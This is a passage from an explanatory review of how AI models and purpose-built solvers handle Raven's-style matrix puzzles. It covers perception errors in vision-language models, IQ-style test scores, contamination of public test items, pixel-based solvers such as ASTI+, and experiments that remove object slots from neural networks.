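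The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and separated "grounding" failures, where a model misreads the puzzle, from "cognitive" ones, where it reasons badly about what is there. Some models described features that weren't in the picture. Others ignored a simple local rule in favour of a pattern across the whole grid, such as a symmetry. Haznitrama and colleagues don't count how many matrix errors were of each kind, so we can't tell which was more common.

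When researchers told the models which patterns to look for, it made no significant difference on average. They take this as evidence that the models are weak at abstract reasoning. A perception problem would explain the result equally well, because a list of rules is little help to a model that has misread the figures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does count errors, and it tests much newer models, though its 544 questions are not Raven's puzzles. The questions are easy for people, and the researchers chose ones that at least one AI model had got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Either could lead a model to the wrong answer on a Raven's matrix.

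More reasoning did little to fix this. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. In these scores, a question counts as correct only if the model answers four versions of it correctly, four times each. By that measure, the November 2026 scores on vision were 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. On a single try across all questions, the three scored 97.8%, 95.6% and 93.4%.

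An AI judge sorted the errors, and a second one agreed on 84% of them. The result shows that the best models still sometimes misread simple pictures, but it is little evidence of how well they find a rule. No analogical reasoning questions passed the researchers' quality checks.

### Drawing the missing panel

In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, Deng (2025) asked six video models to complete matrices without candidate answers to choose from. Each model received a picture of the unfinished 3×3 puzzle and a written instruction, and produced an eight-second video. Human raters and GPT-4o scored how well the video's final frame matched the correct solution on a five-point scale, with four or five counting as success. The human and GPT-4o ratings agreed closely over all the tasks in the study.

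OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 73% of the matrices in late 2025, while the six models tested averaged 42.2%. Sora 2 did well with progressions of shape and number but had trouble with rotations and with puzzles that combined several rules. The test offered no answer choices, so Sora 2 couldn't find the answers by elimination or by exploiting a flaw in the choices like RAVEN's.

But each model attempted only 15 matrices, so Sora 2's score is 11 correct answers. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89%. The puzzles also came from a new generator with simple rules, and Deng reports no human scores for them, so Sora 2's 73% isn't comparable with 73% on RAVEN or the SPM.

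Comparing drawing with choosing is fairer when both use the same puzzles. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) provides 600 matrices designed for this, along with other kinds of puzzle. A model either draws the missing tile or picks it from five candidates. A program accepts a drawing only if its structural similarity to the correct tile is at least 0.997, where 1 means identical. This removes the need for a judge, but because the program compares pixels, it could reject a tile with the right figure drawn slightly out of place.

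### The most recent scores

For newer models, most results on Raven's-type puzzles come from Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI. Lott gives AI models Mensa Norway's online test, which has 35 figure puzzles and is open to anyone, and converts the results into IQs. Models that accept only text need the figures described in words.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 averaged an IQ score of 136 over seven runs in April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both got full marks in September 2026, which the site converts to 151. Because these earlier versions of Claude Fable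 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes, the test can't measure any further progress.

Image input seems to have become less of an obstacle too. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) shows that text-only models held the ten highest scores in June 2025, ahead of the models that worked from images. By July 2026, the vision version of GPT-5.6 tied with the text versions at 136 on a separate, unpublished quiz, according to *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

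Results on a related test also suggest that GPT-5's 28% on RAVEN images is not the present state of the art. Among six of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on matrix images rose and fell with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids (a correlation of 0.87). The best of the six got 31% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series. This evidence is limited, because the tests differ and the correlation comes from only six models.

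### Puzzles the models may have seen

A general-purpose model's training data may include a test's questions and even the answers. This is a serious worry for Mensa Norway's test, which has long been online. It also applies to I-RAVEN, whose puzzles and solutions are openly available, as Camposampiero and colleagues point out. The real Raven's booklets are better protected, but people discuss them.

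Lott responded by writing new questions and keeping them offline. On these, o1 kept its lead over other models in 2024. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 136 and Claude Fable 5 scored 130, when the best scores on the public test were above 140. The two quizzes may differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models had memorised. But a score of 136 on unpublished questions is hard to explain by memorised answers alone. Testing a commercial model weakens the protection, because it sends the questions to the company that runs the model.

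Generating new puzzles, as I-RAVEN-X does, solves the problem more thoroughly, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a newly generated puzzle. The model may still know the rules, since Carpenter's list and the generators' code are public. Li could leave the progression rule out of a small transformer's training and test the effect, but an outside researcher can't do the same with GPT-6 Astra. New puzzles from an old generator therefore test whether a model can recognise and apply familiar rules, not whether it can work out what kind of rule to look for.

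### Human norms for machines

An IQ score reflects how a person ranks among other people. On the usual scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, about 2.3% of people score above 130 and 0.8% above 136.

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* argues for converting AI scores to IQs because readers understand them more easily. It proposes setting aside the argument about what intelligence is, counting how rare a person has to be to match the machine, and reading the equivalent IQ off the bell curve. For mathematics, this gives o1 a score of 144 in 2024, because about one American in 600 qualifies for the competition it was tested on. On Mensa Norway's puzzles that year, o1 did better than about nine people in ten, which corresponds to an IQ of roughly 120. Each figure may fairly describe how o1 did on one task, but neither is its IQ in the psychologist's sense,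 since a person's IQ is useful because it predicts performance on other tasks.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor, resembling Spearman's *g*, accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks. But among the ten models they tested themselves, scores on matrix images had almost no correlation with the average on standard benchmarks (0.09). This result gives no sign that matrix images predict a model's other scores, though the sample was small and several of the models were close to guessing.

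Norms also assume that test-takers find roughly the same things hard. But on Kelly and colleagues' questions, the types that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

New puzzles can rule out memorised answers, but a machine's ranking against people on those puzzles still doesn't predict how it will perform on other tasks. New puzzles also have no norms of their own until many people have taken them, so an IQ from an unpublished quiz depends on how its author matched it to an existing scale.

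ASTI had no training data to memorise, yet its rank on the SPM poorly predicted its rank on the APM. Memorisation is therefore not the only reason that a result on one test may not carry over to another.

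## Whether object-free solvers do without objects

According to Shegeva and Goel, ASTI, the fractal method and the Structural Affinity method do not detect objects. Whether that is right depends on where we look for the objects. There are four questions to ask about any solver:

1. Does the input already contain objects, because someone described or redrew the shapes?
2. Does the program divide each panel into shapes before it looks for a pattern?
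3. Does it start with whole panels but group pixels into parts at some later step?
4. If it is a trained network, do units that correspond to objects form inside it?

The table gives the answers for the main solvers. A dash means the solver has no trained network. The table includes slot networks, which learn to divide a picture into objects. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (Mondal, Webb and Cohen, 2023) applied one to matrix puzzles.

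| Solver | Objects in the input | Divides panels first | Groups pixels later | Object-like units in a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRAVEN, BETTERAVEN | Yes, as symbols | Not needed | No | – |
| Rasmussen and Eliasmith's model | Yes, as symbols | Not needed | No | – |
| Lovett's solvers | Yes, as outlines | Not needed | Regroups edges | – |
| Cirillo and Ström's solver | Yes, as outlines | Not needed | Groups whole elements | – |
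| ARLC, Li's transformer | Yes, as attributes | Not needed | No | Come from the input |
| ASTI | No | No | No | – |
| ASTI+ | No | No | Yes, in two operations | – |
| Fractal Ravens | No | Only into square blocks | No | – |
| Structural Affinity | No | No | No | – |
| Structural Affinity, geometry version | No | No | Yes, to count outlines | – |
| WReN, CoPINet, the inpainting network | No | No | No separate step | Unknown |
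| PrAE | No | Yes, window by window | No | Yes, by design |
| NVSA | No | No | No | Yes, by design |
| Slot networks | No | Yes, after training | No | Yes, by design |
| Vision-language models | No | Only into square patches | No separate step | Yes, at least for photographs |

The three methods that Shegeva and Goel name work without objects, but two successors to those methods, ASTI+ and the geometry version of Structural Affinity, group pixels into parts.

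### Cutting up the page

None of the object-free solvers starts from a whole test page. Kunda and colleagues cut out the panels for ASTI, and a program written specifically for Raven's pages cuts them out for ASTI+. The geometry version of Structural Affinity finds the grid, cuts out the six pictures and can crop off any printed text. Even Hua and Kunda's inpainting network received a picture assembled from separate panels.

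Many panels contain only one figure, so cutting out the panel also separates that figure from every other figure on the page. ASTI can then turn or slide a triangle without finding it first, because the picture contains nothing else. If a panel has two figures, cutting it out doesn't separate them from each other, and ASTI has to move both together.

Vision-language models often don't receive the panels as separate images. In Haznitrama and colleagues' test, the matrix and its eight candidate answers formed one image, so a model had to find the panels as well as the figures in them.

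### Connected parts in ASTI+

One of ASTI+'s operations, *rearrange*, moves the parts of a panel separately. Suppose panel A has a ring at the top left and a bar at the bottom left. In B, the ring has moved to the top right and the bar has stayed where it was. C has a cross at the top left and a dot at the bottom left. The operation works as follows:

1. It splits A, B and C into connected parts, which are groups of black pixels that touch. If the three panels don't have the same number of parts, it gives up.
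2. It pairs the parts of A with those of B so that the total Jaccard similarity is as high as possible. The ring goes with the ring and the bar with the bar.
3. It pairs the parts of C with those of A so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The cross goes with the ring and the dot with the bar.
4. It moves each part of C as its partner moved. The cross goes to the top right and the dot stays put.

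No turn, flip or shift of the whole panel could produce this result.

The other operation, *shadow mask unite*, fills in closed outlines by blackening any white area surrounded by black pixels. This lets ASTI+ find where two figures overlap. Their outlines may share only the few pixels where the lines cross, but the filled shapes share a large area.

Yang and colleagues write that their operations work on pixels "without re-representing visual information in terms of higher-order features". That is hard to reconcile with *rearrange*, because after its first step the program has a list of separate things. It can count them and match each one with a partner, as BETTERAVEN does with the shapes in its descriptions.

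But the parts have no names or attributes, and they often differ from the shapes a person would see. Each dot in a dotted line is a separate part, while panel C of the bar example is a single part, although it combines two bars. A speck on the scan counts as a part and can make the operation abort, and a one-pixel gap can prevent an outline from being filled. ASTI+ therefore detects objects only in the sense of connected patches of black, and doesn't recognise shapes such as triangles.

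The two operations probably account for little of the score. The version of ASTI in Kunda's dissertation had neither and still solved 50 SPM problems, compared with 57 for ASTI+. Yang and colleagues did not test ASTI+ with only these two operations removed, so we don't know how many of the extra problems depend on them.

They also point out that a solver can represent different things in different ways, so calling a whole solver visual or propositional is inaccurate. ASTI+, for example, stores figures as pictures but the relations between them as propositions.

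### The case against redrawing

Kunda and colleagues give three reasons for using scans instead of clean copies. People take the test on paper, so a program should work from the same page. Scans also test whether a pixel method can handle irregularities, such as supposedly identical figures that differ slightly. Their main reason is that whoever redraws a problem may change it without noticing, and may favour a particular solver if they know how it works.

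They illustrate this with two striped circles that look so alike that someone redrawing them would be tempted to draw one and copy it. But the stripes in one circle are almost the exact negative of those in the other, and the pictures have a similarity of only 0.253, meaning that only about a quarter of the pixels that are black in either circle are black in both. If the stripes are regular, sliding one circle by the width of a stripe would line up the stripes but misalign the outlines. ASTI can't treat the outline and the filling separately.

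Kunda and colleagues' other example is the figure described earlier, which ASTI treated as a quarter turn or a mirror image depending on how they had drawn it. Both examples are good evidence that redrawing can change a pixel solver's score. They also show how much such a solver depends on details that people ignore. If the figures were scanned, a chance variation in printing could just as arbitrarily determine whether the solver chose rotation or reflection.

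The usual reply is that people also see shapes before they reason about them. Mondal, Webb and Cohen cite research going back to 1984 as evidence that people organise what they see into objects. This evidence is a good reason to build a solver that finds shapes, but a weaker reason to give it the shapes in advance, since people have to find them on the page themselves.

Evidence that people solve some problems visually doesn't show that they do so without objects, because a person could picture a problem as separate objects. Kunda and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that compared "figural" Raven's problems with "analytic" ones. The figural problems mainly activated regions involved in remembering locations and objects, while the analytic problems also activated regions involved in verbal memory and planning.

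### Set A and Set D as opposite tests

Set A, with its continuous patterns, should favour pixels. Set D, where many panels contain several figures, should favour shapes.

The early results fit this prediction. The 2013 versions of ASTI did very well on Set A and very badly on Set D, where Cirillo and Ström's shape-based solver did well. Kunda and colleagues compared the solvers and found no published attempt at Set A by a program that used propositional descriptions. Carpenter and colleagues had tried only one of the four APM problems similar to those in Set A, and that one contained separate figures.

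Later results weaken both halves of the contrast. Lovett and Forbus's model solved all of Set A, mostly without its texture-matching method. The early fractal method solved seven problems in Set D, two more than in Set C, without separating any figures. The dissertation version of ASTI, which added diagonals, solved eight.

So Set D tests both whether a solver represents objects and whether it can look beyond rows and columns. Even when panels contain several figures, a solver may not need to find shapes first. If ASTI explained a panel's pixels with one operation after another, as Kunda and colleagues suggested, it would separate the figures by how they change.

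### Taking the objects out of a network

Neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove the part that separates objects and train the network again. Mondal, Webb and Cohen did this with their Slot Transformer Scoring Network (STSN). Its method of finding objects, slot attention, works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns a panel into a grid of vectors, one for each location.
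2. The program creates a set of slots, which are vectors with random starting values. For I-RAVEN, each panel gets nine.
3. The slots compete for each location. If mₖ measures how well slot k matches a location, its share of that location is exp(mₖ) / Σ exp(mⱼ).
4. Each slot updates itself from the locations it has claimed, in proportion to its shares. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.
5. A decoder tries to redraw the panel from the slots, one picture per slot.

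If a location's match score is 2 for one slot and 0 for another, the first slot gets 88% of the location and the second gets 12%. A transformer then scores a candidate using the candidate's slots and those of the eight given panels.

Nobody labels the objects during training. The network learns by reducing a combined error:

total error = λ × redrawing error + answer error

With λ at 1,000, STSN solved 95.7% of I-RAVEN. With λ at 100, several objects tended to end up in the same slot, and the score fell to 90.1%. With λ at 1, the score fell to 74.2%, but the redrawn panels no longer resembled the originals, so the network may have lost other information besides the boundaries between objects.

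In the main comparison, the researchers gave each panel one slot, which held an average of the whole picture. Both versions trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The table shows the percentage of I-RAVEN puzzles solved:

| Layout | With slots | One slot per panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 97.8 | 90.0 | 7.8 |
| 2×2 grid | 92.5 | 71.0 | 21.5 |
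| 3×3 grid | 84.7 | 59.4 | 25.3 |
| Left and right | 96.4 | 73.8 | 22.6 |
| Up and down | 96.7 | 75.4 | 21.3 |
| One figure inside another | 96.5 | 74.5 | 22.0 |
| Grid inside a figure | 89.6 | 53.0 | 36.6 |
| **All layouts** | **93.4** | **71.0** | **22.4** |

The score fell most for the layout with a grid inside a figure, as we would expect if separating objects helps. But it also fell by 7.8 points for single figures, which have only one object to find. Each slot holds 32 numbers, so the full network passes on 288 numbers per panel and the reduced one only 32. This loss of capacity may explain some of the 22-point difference.

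Another network, the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), divides each panel by fixed location, regardless of what the panel contains. With the same training aids as STSN, it solved 95.5% of I-RAVEN, while STSN solved 95.7%. When Mondal, Webb and Cohen gave SCL slots, its score fell to 90.4%. Fixed locations work well in I-RAVEN, where figures occupy standard positions. In PGM, where shapes and lines often overlap, SCL solved 88.9% and STSN solved 98.2%.

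### Later experiments

*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) reports a better-controlled test, which replaced the slots with a fixed 4×4 grid so that the network still received several vectors per picture. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) reports a test that removed the slots from SLOT-DWN, a network that compares objects using small look-up tables. Both teams trained their networks on puzzles made from five symbols and tested them on puzzles made from 95 others. In the relational matching task, the network is given two symbols, either the same or different, and has to choose another pair with the same relation.

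Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, kept the main part of the language model LLaMA2 fixed and trained only the part that turned pictures into its input. They tested the model on ACRE, where it sees which groups of objects switch on a light and must predict whether a new group will. The model received either whole pictures or objects cut out in advance.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each experiment. It includes GAMR, a network that normally shifts its attention around the whole picture, with and without slots:

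| Network | Task | With separate objects | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Abstractor | Relational matching | 91.6 | 49.9 |
| Slot Abstractor | Same or different | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| Slot Abstractor | Distribution of three | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| Slot Abstractor | Identity rules | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| SLOT-DWN | Relational matching | 88.5 | 57.4 |
| SLOT-DWN | Distribution of three | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| GAMR | Relational matching | 59.6 | 72.2 |
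| GAMR | Distribution of three | 32.8 | 68.6 |
| LLaMA2 | ACRE | 93.2 | 75.1 |

Representing objects separately helped every network except GAMR. Without separate objects, the Slot Abstractor did no better than chance (50%) on relational matching, but its scores on the other tasks fell much less. How it processes the objects mattered more on those tasks. The network normally passes on comparisons between objects but not their individual features. Replacing this step with ordinary attention lowered its score on distribution of three to 43.9%, far below the 89.1% it scored without separate objects.

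SLOT-DWN also needed its objects in a consistent order. When Say Eren and colleagues stopped sorting the objects by position, its score on distribution of three fell to 56.3%, lower than when they removed the slots.

On ACRE, the model scored 93.2% with cut-out pictures of the objects and 94.1% with a symbolic description of every object. Most of the benefit therefore came from separating the objects, and naming their attributes added little. However, the researchers had separated the objects perfectly, and a solver that has to do this itself will make mistakes.

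Object-based models have not solved the problem of unfamiliar values. On PGM's extrapolation split, STSN scored 20.4% and the Slot Abstractor 39.3%. Both had an advantage, because the part that finds objects had also trained on pictures from the neutral split, which include the withheld sizes and greys. STSN's low score suggests that seeing the new values beforehand is not enough and that the difficulty is not only visual.

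### Objects without slots

A network may also learn to group parts of a picture without slots. Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, tested this with DINOv2, a network trained on photographs. It divides a picture into square patches and produces a vector for each. The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from two of these vectors, x and y, whether the patches belong to the same object:

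s = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here W and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The patch vectors indicated more accurately than the slots which patches belonged together, even though DINOv2 has no part designed to find objects.

Patches also worked better than slots as input to language models. In one test, a model had to locate an object in a photograph from a description. With the language model Vicuna-7B, it scored 67.4% using DINOv2's patches and at most 45.1% using slots built from them. Increasing the number of slots from seven to 144 did not close the gap on the other tests, and Dev and colleagues conclude that slots discard useful detail.

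These were photographs, which are much harder to divide into objects than Raven's figures, so the result doesn't contradict STSN's success on matrices. But it does mean we can't call a network object-free just because it has no built-in slots. The probe learned from labelled objects, so it shows that the patch vectors contain information about objects, but not that the network uses it. A similar probe could show whether WReN and CoPINet, which learned only from puzzles, contain this information. Researchers would then have to remove it and see whether the answers change to find out whether the networks use it.
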